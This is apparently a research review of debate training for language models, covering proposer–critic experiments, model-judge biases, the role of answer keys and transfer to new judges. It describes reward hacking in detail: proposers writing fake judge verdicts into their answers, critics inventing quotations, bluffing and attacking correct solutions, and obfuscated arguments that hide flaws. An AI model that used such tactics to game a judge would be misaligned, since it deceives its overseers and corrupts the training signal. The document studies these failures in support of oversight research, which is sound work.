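Longer debates also use more computation, so the improvement might have come from the extra text rather than the argument. To check this, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean. The same comparison would be useful before using debate on a new kind of task, since longer thinking is much simpler to set up.

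The main patterns also appeared with other debaters and judges, and on 30 problems chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time. The samples are small, and Arcadia Alignment says they do not support broad conclusions.

### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues concluded from preliminary runs with fixed critics that debate training does improve the model's own answers, but they give no figures for those runs. Arcadia Alignment saw almost no benefit from choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using ordinary prompted ones.

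There is good theoretical reason to expect training the critic to matter. In their post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent the source. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are also a fixed source of reward, so a proposer could learn which errors the critic overlooks, just as it can learn which ones the judge does.

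*RLAC* (2025) shows this happening in a related method. A model wrote short biographies, and a critic picked out a claim that was likely to be false. A separate checker compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned the reward if the claim was false, and the writer earned it otherwise.

With a fixed critic, the writer became more cautious. Its correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, and its incorrect facts fell from 12.1 to 3.8. With a trained critic, it wrote 21.6 correct facts and 4.8 incorrect ones. The share of correct facts was almost the same with both critics, but the number of correct facts increased only with the trained critic.

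The same study also tested code. The share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final models solved 92.1% and 93.3% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, which is a difference of only two problems.

This supports the claim that a model can learn to evade a fixed critic. It is weaker evidence for training a critic in debate, because the checker doesn't reward a critic for claiming that a correct solution is wrong. In a debate, a critic can earn reward for that claim by persuading the judge, and training also makes it better at doing so.

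Arcadia Alignment gives several reasons why its experiments might have missed a real benefit. The proposer may not have been under enough optimisation pressure to exploit the ordinary critic. The problems may have been so easy that adding any critic brought accuracy close to its limit. The estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, because they depended on a handful of extreme critiques. When debates included a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly on programming problems, but the difference was within the margin of error.

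Results varied across problems in ways the average does not show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. On one problem, even the best critique identified no such input, and selecting stronger critiques made the proposer less accurate.

One published example shows what this kind of selection rewards. The task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. Two critiques tested it on a network with a centre and two arms, each one step long, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated the answer as 6, so it found no error, and the judge was left 59% confident in the solution. The stronger critique calculated the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to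 zero.

Both calculations are wrong. The walker takes one step to reach the end of one arm and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the true answer is 5. The formula does fail on this network, so the stronger critique led the judge to the right verdict, but its arithmetic was faulty. The selection favoured a critique that contradicted the solution, which happened to be wrong this time.

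The two teams used ordinary critics differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. For each solution, Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's scores over 50 ordinary critiques. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each sampled solution received one critique, although the judge voted on it eight times. A single critique may miss an error that several of the 50 would catch. A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores, and that choosing the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

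Averaging over many untrained critiques may therefore work where a single untrained critic fails. A training run could test this by giving each solution several critiques from a fixed critic. The proposer could still learn that critic's blind spots, a problem that best-of-N cannot reveal.

Lechner and colleagues instead raise the possibility that the critic should sometimes cooperate with the proposer. They construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn to answer reliably after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposing debaters never can. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal as much as possible about the judge's standard, while a critic whose only goal is to win the current debate may have no reason to.

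Cooperative debate is hard to turn into a training method. Lechner and colleagues assume that cooperating debaters both aim for the correct answer, but without an answer key, developers can only reward them based on the judge's verdict. Debaters that are both rewarded when the judge approves could work together to fool it. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win.

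The evidence so far supports including a critic more clearly than it supports training one. The case for training the critic should be stronger in longer runs, because the proposer has more time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. However, longer runs should also increase the risk that a trained critic learns to exploit the judge.

### What debate training costs

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate training took longer than the baseline to reach its peak. They expected this because debate used a lower learning rate and split its batches between two roles. They also say that debate makes the software more complicated and the training harder to manage.

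Wells and colleagues report the costs of a smaller experiment. Each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a 100-step run cost about $250. They kept the cost down by limiting each turn to 768 tokens. At that rate, testing four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000, but a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

Best-of-N can cost more than training. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 on each problem with rebuttals, enough to pay for two of these small training runs, though its debater was much more capable than Qwen3. Judging added only about $3 per problem.

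## How do debaters learn to exploit a model judge?

A model judge has some predictable biases. For example, it may approve long answers more often than short ones, whatever they contain. A debater rewarded for winning tends to learn habits that exploit these biases, even if nobody intends it to. In the mathematics experiments, proposers without an opponent learned to write comments as if they were the judge, and critics learned to attack correct solutions.

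### What sways a model judge

Most of the evidence about judges' leanings comes from studies in which a model grades chatbot answers. Strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time in such tests, as Elasky and colleagues note, but they also have consistent biases that could affect a judge reading a debate:

- Judges favour longer answers, even when the extra text is repetitive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect at roughly 10–20%.
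- They favour an answer because of its position, such as coming first. The difference can reach 10–15 percentage points, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).
- They tend to agree with whoever is speaking. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, although consultants argued for the right answer only half the time.
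- They respond to confidence and polish. They often prefer assertive statements even when these are wrong, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns, and fake references and rich formatting can sway them too, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).
- They favour answers written by themselves or by similar models, by roughly 10–25% in the estimate from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*.

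These sizes are only a rough guide because judges differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges' preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's model may fail for another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that assess images as well as text were more vulnerable to length than to position.

A debater can exploit a judge's bias only if it can change the trait the judge favors. In self-play, one model writes both sides, so a judge's preference for models from its own family gives neither side an advantage. But a debater can change its length and tone from one speech to the next, so it can exploit a judge's preferences about those.

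### From a leaning to a habit

An invented example shows how training can make a confident tone a habit. A proposer solves 60% of its problems. The judge approves 80% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.60. When the proposer writes more confidently, the judge approves 90% of the correct solutions and 50% of the wrong ones, and the average reward rises to 0.74. Solving 70% of the problems in the original tone would raise the average reward only to 0.65.

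The training procedure does not distinguish between these two sources of reward. Among several attempts at one problem, the confident ones score higher on average, so training makes confident writing more likely.

The new tone also reduces how much the proposer gains by being right. At first the judge approved correct solutions 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and now the difference is 40. If the proposer finds further tricks that bring both approval rates to 90%, it will gain nothing by solving the problem. This could explain why, in the runs without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

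### A proposer that writes its own verdict

In those runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the proposer began inserting comments written as if by the judge or the absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. These habits were associated with high reward even when the answers were wrong.

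Meanwhile, the judge checked the proposer's work less. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the proposer's steps, even though the judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

One published solution is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Over the day, the boss adds nine letters to the pile in numerical order. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first, followed by any subset of the first seven letters, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

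But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be missing from it. The correct total is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After reaching 128, the proposer wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean, although no critic was taking part. The real judge approved the answer but apparently had not followed the argument closely, because its evaluation put letter 9 last in the typing order and the solution had put it first.

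Nobody has shown exactly why this commentary works. The judge is a language model that predicts what text comes next, so one favourable evaluation in the transcript may make another more likely. Kenton and colleagues partly automated their analysis of the transcripts, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand which tricks debate prevents. When they added a critic, most of these habits disappeared late in training, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

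### Critics that attack everything

With the standard judge, the critic settled on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or left unjustified, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

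In two published debates, the standard judge accepted a valid critique and rejected an invalid one. In the first, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, and it used a boundary value that no such numbers can reach. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. In the second, the proposer had correctly found when three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed it had mishandled the case where the first term is zero, but the judge checked that case and dismissed the objection.

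The weakened judge was much easier to fool. Critics arguing before this judge mostly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. When they had a valid point, it was usually that the proposer had copied something incorrectly.

Wells and colleagues saw a similar change with a different debater and judge. Their critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or short of a proof. In the longer debates, some critics first agreed that the solution looked correct and then rejected it in their final statement. The proposer's rebuttal came between these two statements, so the proposer had no chance to answer the objection.

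As a result, the weaker judge in that study rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge did the same, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

### Why invented objections pay

A critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution. Suppose the judge would approve a correct solution 90% of the time if the critic confirmed it, and 75% of the time if the critic invented a flaw. The critic would then be rewarded 10% of the time for confirming the solution and 25% of the time for inventing a flaw. Confirming it would earn more only if an invented flaw made the judge more likely to approve the solution than a confirmation did.

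The problem grows as the proposer improves, because more of the critic's practice is in arguing against correct answers. That share rises from half when the proposer solves half of its problems to three-quarters when it solves three-quarters of them.

The critic also benefits from going second, because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution. If there is no rebuttal, the judge also reads the attack last. Wells and colleagues attribute the harsh critiques to the critic having the last word and to the one-sided reward, and they expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks.

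It may also be hard to persuade the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics with the answer key on solutions from a fixed proposer. One critic was rewarded for labelling solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded for convincing the model judge of the correct verdict, whether by defending the solution or attacking it, and it improved only slowly.

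The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the model could recognise many errors but not convince the judge of them. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either would make honest criticism earn less reward than it should. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players.

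### A flaw too deep to check

Even a judge with none of these biases could lose track of a dispute that is too hard to check. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones and hides the flaw where finding it would take too much work. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where.

The prover–estimator protocol is meant to prevent this. The estimator gives a probability for every smaller claim, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. In theory, a prover gains nothing by hiding an error if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. Guan and Hou tried to train models to use this protocol.

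The paper's abstract reports play that exploits the estimator or becomes uninformative, but the detailed results mostly show models that failed to learn. The prover remained almost identical to the model it started from, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every step, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim it was supposed to break down.

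A player that cannot tell true claims from false ones can safely estimate 50%, because the penalty is then always 0.25. But if all estimates are near 50%, the prover and the judge learn almost nothing from them. Guan and Hou say that a prover with fixed weights would probably have behaved much as the trained one did. If so, the trained prover is unlikely to have learned to exploit anything.

The team blames a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can teach, and argues that small scale is not the only cause. Their experiments cannot separate the effects of this mismatch from those of scale. The main runs used 1-billion-parameter models for at most 100 rounds, and the prover's weights changed only every fifth round. An 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds and did no better. The debates were also short, the stronger models'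 labels for the final claims were noisy, and the team did not measure obfuscation. The study shows that a protocol with sound incentives in theory can still give small models too little to learn from, but it provides little evidence about whether capable models would exploit the protocol.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because users only ever see the proposer's first answer. The accuracy results partly support this position. Both they and Wells and colleagues found that the proposer became more accurate in runs with a misleading critic, even though the judges' verdicts got worse.

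A worse judge still has a cost, even if its verdicts favour correct answers on average. In the earlier invented example, a harsh critic pushed the judge's approval rates down from 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones to 20% and 5%. If each solution receives one vote, the number of attempts needed to tell good solutions from bad ones with a given reliability is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{c(1-c) + w(1-w)}{(c-w)^2}$$

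where $c$ is the approval rate for correct solutions and $w$ is the rate for wrong ones. The top of the fraction measures the randomness of the votes, and the bottom is the square of the difference that training has to detect. The result is about 0.83 at the original rates and 9.2 at the lower ones, so training then needs about eleven times as many attempts. The proposer can still improve, but each debate teaches it much less.

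A critic that lies is therefore tolerable only while the judge still favours correct solutions by a useful margin. That margin seems to have disappeared in the early runs without a word limit.

An answer key lets developers measure that margin. Without one, they would see the critic winning more often but could not easily tell whether it was finding more real errors or inventing more false ones. They could read sample debates, as both teams did, but on a hard question they might struggle as much as the judge to decide which objections were sound.

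Kenton and colleagues hoped their critic models would argue like determined lawyers, but found that the critiques also contained "a lot of silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". The critic's advantage is useful in one respect, because it forces the proposer to write a solution that can withstand hostile reading. But a proposer trained this way learns to withstand the objections that impress the judge, which may not be the ones a careful reader would raise.

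### Remedies tested during training

Limiting the length of critiques is the simplest and most effective remedy so far. The word limits that Kenton and colleagues set kept accuracy near its peak, with similar results at all three lengths. At 150 words, though, critics used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. The team ran each limit only once with the standard prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer critiques could become before the problem returned.

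Word limits counteract the judge's preference for length, which Khan and colleagues had also noticed in debates between untrained models. But the limits may not leave a critic room to explain a subtle error. A critic can often point to one faulty line in the solution to a competition problem, whereas an objection to a philosophical argument may need 150 words just to state the other side's position fairly.

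Rebuttals are the other remedy with direct evidence behind it, but only when the judge is weak. With rebuttals, the weakened judge's evaluations focused more on the mathematics. In one published example, the critic vaguely questioned the proposer's use of calculus, the proposer explained why the step was standard, and the judge approved the correct answer.

However, the rebuttal also let the proposer use the critic's tactics. The proposer wrote in bold and capital letters and accused the critic of misrepresentation. Whichever player speaks last can mislead the judge, and rebuttals seem to have done so on the formal proofs in Arcadia Alignment's experiments.

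Another approach is to improve the judge. The fine-tuned judge that Arnesen and colleagues used was much less easily persuaded by lone consultants than the one Michael described. Training a judge on correct answers, as in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, requires an answer key, so it can't be used directly for most philosophical questions.

The automatic quotation check from the story experiments needs no answer key. It could also have caught the critics that invented quotations from a mathematics solution, since the program would only have to search the solution's text, but nobody has reported trying it there. It would not catch a false calculation. The check also helps only if the judge uses the result. Khan and colleagues found that their judge gave credit to unverified quotations, despite a warning, until they changed its prompt.

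Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, but this did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

### Remedies that debate training has yet to test

Khan and colleagues corrected for position bias in debates between untrained models by averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead recommends recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Both methods require judging each debate twice, and they suit debates in which both sides write their speeches at the same time. Swapping the order would help less against a critic that has already read the solution, because the critic keeps that advantage wherever its text appears.

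Wells and colleagues suggest having both players write their final statements simultaneously. Neither could then save its attack until the other had no reply, unless the other could do the same. The critic would still be able to study a finished solution before its first turn.

A jury of different models might help with biases that the models do not share. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, all eight votes came from the same judge. If a bluff persuades that judge 70% of the time, collecting more votes only estimates that rate more precisely. Judges from several model families might respond differently to length, given the variation reported in *Judging the Judges*, but a jury costs more to run, and a confident tone could still sway every member.

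Wells and colleagues also propose penalising a critic heavily if the proposer can show that its objection is unfounded. This would reduce the incentive to bluff. But if the same judge decides whether the objection is unfounded, the proposer gains a reason to make sound objections look bad. A separate checker, like the one in *RLAC*, would work only for claims that it can look up.

Another suggestion, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to require a detailed explanation before the verdict, so that the judge relies less on superficial cues. The judge in the runs without a critic already wrote explanations, but they became shorter and shallower as the proposer learned to persuade it. Even an explanation written before the verdict can be a rationalization. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the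 choice by praising the style.

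## Where do answer keys enter if they are not the reward?

Debaters can train without correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues write that judges became more accurate "without the requirement of a ground truth supervision signal", and Kenton and colleagues deliberately kept correct answers out of training in their debate runs. Both claims are true of the debaters' reward, but the researchers also used answer keys to choose questions, build judges, compare designs and decide which results to report. Some of these uses only measure the result, while others help to produce it. A developer working on philosophical questions would have no answer key for any of them.

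We can tell whether an answer key affects training or is only used to measure the results by asking what would change if someone deleted the key, or swapped its right and wrong answers, at some point in the experiment. If Kenton and colleagues had lost their key just before a debate run began, every update to the model's weights would have been the same, and they would have lost only the accuracy curves. Losing it a few months earlier, while they were still choosing which kind of debate to run, might have changed the outcome.

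The table lists the uses that six studies document. The last three studies ran debates without training any debaters.

| Study | Source of the two sides | Judge | Choosing questions | Choosing designs or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | The key: correct answer and a tempting wrong one | Trained on correct answers in some runs | Questions that most hurried readers got wrong | Judge had to beat one that saw no arguments before training went ahead |
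| Arnesen and colleagues | The key: correct answer and a tempting wrong one | Trained on human verdicts, about 10% of them wrong | Questions that most hurried readers got wrong | Reward formula and learning rate chosen by win rate; prompts changed "to improve results" |
| Kenton and colleagues | Proposer's own answer | Existing model, unchanged | Problems that left the model room to improve | Weaker variants dropped; most accurate point of each run reported |
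| Elasky and colleagues | Proposer's own answer | Existing models, unchanged | Datasets with wrong labels or too few mistakes dropped | Questions from the judge left out after they had no clear effect on accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer's own answer | Existing models, unchanged | Problems solved in 5–60% of attempts | Future protocols to be compared by proposer accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | The key: true and false statements written by hand | People, and existing models | Topics few people know well | Judges grouped by whether their earlier belief was right |

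### Questions with one right answer

The prompts in these experiments often state that the question has an answer. Arnesen and colleagues told the debaters that each question "has a single correct answer" and told the judge that exactly one side was defending it. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer that all the questions were solvable. These statements were true, and they help the judge because, if one of two answers must be right, a good objection to one is also evidence for the other. This inference doesn't hold in a debate about what knowledge is, since both definitions could be wrong.

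In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan gave the judge even more information. Its prompt stated that the question writer and a second reader had agreed on the correct answer, and that the other answer was the wrong one readers found most plausible. A judge could use this without reading the arguments, for example by distrusting whichever answer looks right at first sight, but nobody tested whether this judge did.

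In both story experiments, the two sides also came from the answer key, which guaranteed that one debater defended the correct answer. Each question originally had four options, so two picked at random would include the correct one only half the time. In the other half, both debaters would defend wrong answers, and the judge would still reward one of them. Using the key to choose sides doesn't reward either debater for being right, because with a fixed judge, swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" would leave their training unchanged.

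Carro and colleagues also used their answer key to shape the arguments. Alongside each pair of specific statements, they wrote a true and a false view of the whole topic, for example that supersonic airliners have flown and that they never have. Each debater had to argue consistently with the view behind its statement. The researchers added this rule because the models had been trained to be truthful and might otherwise have ended up arguing the same position in different words.

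In the proposer–critic format, the proposer works out its own answer, so it doesn't need an answer key to assign it a side. This makes the format better suited to open questions, though there is no guarantee that either player will mention the right answer.

### Keeping the questions where debate can help

Most of these studies also used a key to filter their questions. Arcadia Alignment, for example, sampled many solutions to each problem and kept problems that the model solved only some of the time. This makes sense because if all 50 solutions to a problem are correct, or all 50 are wrong, picking the one the judge rates highest cannot change accuracy.

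The filter makes a real effect easier to see, but also makes it look larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. If selection raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on a third of the problems and cannot change it on the rest, the gain over the full set is less than 7 points. Arcadia Alignment repeated its comparison on randomly chosen problems, but only from those the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so this check also depended on the answer key.

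Elasky and colleagues put much of their effort into finding datasets with reliable answer keys. In their June post, they report abandoning BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because the labels were too often wrong. They dropped four others, including a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, because their models already solved about as many problems as the labels could confirm. They also corrected the labels of a set of olympiad problems before using it.

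This is mostly harmless, since bad labels add noise to any measurement. But it removes the tasks where it is hardest to say what counts as correct, which are the ones most like philosophy.

### Teaching the judge

Radhakrishnan trained the judge on correct answers, which is the clearest case of an answer key influencing training without entering the debaters' reward. If the answers had been swapped, the judge would have learned to prefer the wrong side, and the debaters would have received higher rewards for persuading it of wrong answers.

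The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research agenda by Anthropic and New York University that called for a judge "explicitly and extensively trained" on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. The aim was for the debaters and the judge to learn together what a convincing argument looks like.

The comments below the update give an example of how the answer key helped. In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater learned a phrase that swayed the judge. When defending a wrong answer, it would open by admitting that the correct answer might seem right "at first glance", then say that a closer look supported its own side. This stopped once the judge was trained in parallel, probably because a judge trained with the correct answers could learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a wrong answer. Without the key, the debater might have kept using the phrase, and its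 win rate would have looked like progress.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier studies, using the human judges' verdicts and stated confidence as the labels. They estimate that about one in ten of those verdicts was wrong. Because the judge learned from the human judges, changing which answers were marked correct at this stage would not have affected it.

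The answer key had already had some influence, though, because Michael and colleagues had scored their human judges against it. Researchers could also collect human verdicts on philosophical debates, but with no answer key to score the judges against, they would not know whether a tenth or half of the verdicts were wrong.

The remaining studies used existing models as judges without training them further. Even these judges may have gained some of their skill from answer keys, because developers now often train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

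### Trying ten protocols and keeping the best

Researchers refine debate protocols by trial and error, adjusting the prompts, the number of turns, the word limits and the learning rate, and keeping what works. How much this process relies on the answer key depends on how they judge what works.

Arnesen and colleagues made several of these choices by win rate, including the reward formula. They lowered the learning rate in the second pass because that produced a stronger debater, and tried the same change for consultants, but it didn't help. A developer could do all of this for philosophical questions. They also changed prompts borrowed from Khan and colleagues "to improve results", but the paper doesn't say whether this meant more wins or more accurate verdicts.

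Kenton and colleagues relied more on accuracy, for instance when they dropped pairwise comparison, numbered steps and fixed critics. They could not have told from the reward alone that these variants were no improvement. They could partly see the need for a word limit without a key, because the critic began to win almost every debate. A critic might also win that often because the solutions are bad, but the key ruled this out.

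This kind of selection can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a team tries ten protocols, each on a different set of 400 questions, and all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. Chance alone will typically move each measurement by about 2.3 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will average about 73.5%. If the team keeps the protocol with the highest score and reports that score, it will overstate the protocol's accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. Testing the chosen protocol on fresh questions would give about 70%.

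Now suppose the ten protocols really differ, with accuracies spread evenly from 60% to 75%. The best one will still score about 75% on fresh questions, so the gain is real. But a team without an answer key might have chosen any of the ten, and would have averaged 67.5%. The other 7.5 points come from using the key to choose. Testing on fresh questions corrects for luck in that choice, but it doesn't show how well the team would have done without a key.

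Using the answer key to choose one protocol out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Using the key as a reward could convey one bit for each two-option question, or 1,252 bits for the questions on which Arnesen and colleagues trained. A model cannot learn the answers to hundreds of problems from three bits, so anything the debaters learn about mathematics must come from somewhere else. Three bits are still enough to choose a protocol in which the critic finds errors over one in which it pressures the judge.

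Choosing a judge prompt by its measured gain can inflate the reported advantage of debate. For one of the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, a simpler judge prompt roughly halved debate's advantage over consultancy. They treat the smaller figure as the more dependable estimate and say they limited their prompt revisions to avoid overfitting.

### Choosing where to stop

Training produces a series of slightly different models, and researchers have to choose which one to report. For each run, Kenton and colleagues averaged accuracy over small groups of neighbouring measurements and estimated a plausible range for each average. They picked the point where the lower end of that range was highest and used the accuracy around that point as the run's peak.

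The team therefore used the same validation answers to choose the model and to score it, which inflates the result just as picking the best of ten protocols does. Averaging and using the lower end of the range reduce this inflation but don't remove it. The comparison between debate and the judge alone is more reliable than either figure, because the team treated both the same way. But debate may have benefited slightly more, because its accuracy stayed near the peak for longer, which left more good points to choose from.

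This doesn't affect the finding that debate stayed accurate, because that finding describes the whole curve. The team used the answer key to see that accuracy was holding up, but the key didn't cause this.

Arnesen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by testing versions from across the final pass of training and reporting the trend. Their four-point gain compares the start of that pass with the end, so they did not have to search for the most accurate version.

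### What happens when the key is the reward

Rewarding a model according to the answer key is a much more direct use of the key than choosing between protocols. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the proposer this way when they trained on verifiable rewards, which they used as their upper limit. They also tried it for the critic, because the critic's reward in ordinary debates had stopped rising early and they wanted to know whether the critic could do better.

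One critic received a reward for classifying solutions correctly, and another for leading the model judge to the correct verdict. This table shows how their rewards would differ if six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution, assuming the first critic gets 1 for a correct classification and the second gets the share of votes it wins.

| Solution | Critic in an ordinary debate | Critic rewarded for classifying | Critic rewarded for convincing |
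|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 6 of 8 votes accept it | 0.25 | 1 if it says "right" | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 6 of 8 votes accept it | 0.25 | 1 if it says "wrong" | 0.25 |

In an ordinary debate, the critic's reward is the same in both rows because it depends only on the votes. The other two rewards depend on whether the solution is right.

Both rewards used the same labels, but only the classifying critic learned its task reasonably well. With an answer key in the reward, a critic can learn which verdict it should have aimed for, but it still has to persuade the judge to reach it. If a critic failed to improve on a question without a key, a developer could not tell whether it was failing to find errors or to convince the judge of them.

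Guan and Hou also included correctness labels from stronger models in the reward, but their small models barely improved.

A key can also enter the reward through a small exception. Elasky and colleagues describe a game for future training runs in which the proposer and critic normally earn nothing when they agree, but both lose reward if they agree on a wrong answer. If an answer key determines which answers are wrong, the training requires a key. If the judge determines it, the players can still escape the penalty by agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge believes.

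### What is left when there is no key

Without an answer key, a developer can still write two opposing positions but can't guarantee that one of them is true. In the survey of philosophers described earlier, 30.6% held that knowledge has no analysis. A debate between justified true belief and a rival definition would leave out that view. Telling the judge that one side must be right would then be a mistake, and might make the judge more confident than the arguments justify.

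Disagreement between models can partly replace an answer key for filtering questions by difficulty. Jiang and colleagues kept questions on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. Only the second condition needs a key. Disagreement alone cannot show whether a model has room to improve on a question.

Researchers can still train a judge on human verdicts, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. The judge would then learn to predict what those people find convincing. It would also learn any mistake that most of them share, and there would be no correct answers to expose it.

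Without an answer key, developers would also lose some checks before training. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first confirm, on the tasks they care about, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody can compute this difference in accuracy for philosophical questions, but a developer could still read transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or merely repeats them.

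Without an answer key, developers can still decide when to stop training by matching earlier versions of the model against later ones, as Kenton and colleagues did. In that experiment, the matches and the accuracy curve gave about the same stopping point, but this is a single case, and the team needed the key to know that the two agreed. The method also doesn't work for training without a critic, because the model has no opponent.

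Answer keys are hardest to replace when choosing the debate protocol. Without a key, a developer can still compare protocols by win rate, stability or length, but none of these would reliably separate better arguments from better tricks. The obvious alternative is to copy the settings that worked on mathematics, including the word limit and the number of turns, but a protocol for philosophy chosen this way would still depend on the mathematics answer key.

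## Do the skills carry over to new judges, new questions and new fields?

A developer without an answer key for philosophy could train debaters on mathematics or short stories, where a key exists, and hope they also get better at philosophy. The debaters would then face judges, questions and a field that were not part of their training. There is some evidence about new judges and new questions, but none of the debate-training experiments described so far trained debaters in one field and tested them in another. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to fields without an answer key the most critical open question.

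### A second judge from the same company

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model that they had not fine-tuned, judge the same versions of the debaters. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suggest that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned habits that convinced one particular judge.

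A high correlation means that versions that did better with one judge also did better with the other, but the size of the improvement can still differ between judges. Suppose four versions of a debater win 30%, 45%, 55% and 67% of their debates with the first judge, and 40%, 47%, 52% and 58% with the second. The correlation is above 0.99, even though training raised the win rate by 37 points with the first judge and only 18 with the second.

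The contrast with consultancy may also be weaker than the two correlations suggest. Training raised the consultants' win rate far less than the debaters', and when versions differ less, random variation can hide more of the difference and lower the correlation. An untrained judge may also agree with consultants too readily to tell the versions apart, as the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo did.

Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. OpenAI developed both models, probably using overlapping data and similar methods, so a debating habit that misleads one may well mislead the other. The debaters quoted more of the story as training went on, and if both judges give credit for long quotations, relevant or not, later versions of the debaters would win more often with either judge. The training judge did become more accurate, which suggests that at least some of the quotations helped.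 But the comparison with GPT-4o covers only win rates, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's accuracy improved.

A judge from another company would be a harder test, but different companies' models can share weaknesses too. Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini judge and Wells and colleagues used a Llama judge, and in both cases critics learned to attack correct solutions. On a philosophical question, several judges might also share an opinion that is common in their training texts, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that it is right.

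### New problems of the same kind

Kenton and colleagues tested three main methods on mathematics, and with all of them the model earned less reward on new problems than on those it was trained on. This gap was much larger with verifiable rewards than with a model judge, either alone or with a critic. They write that they do not understand why.

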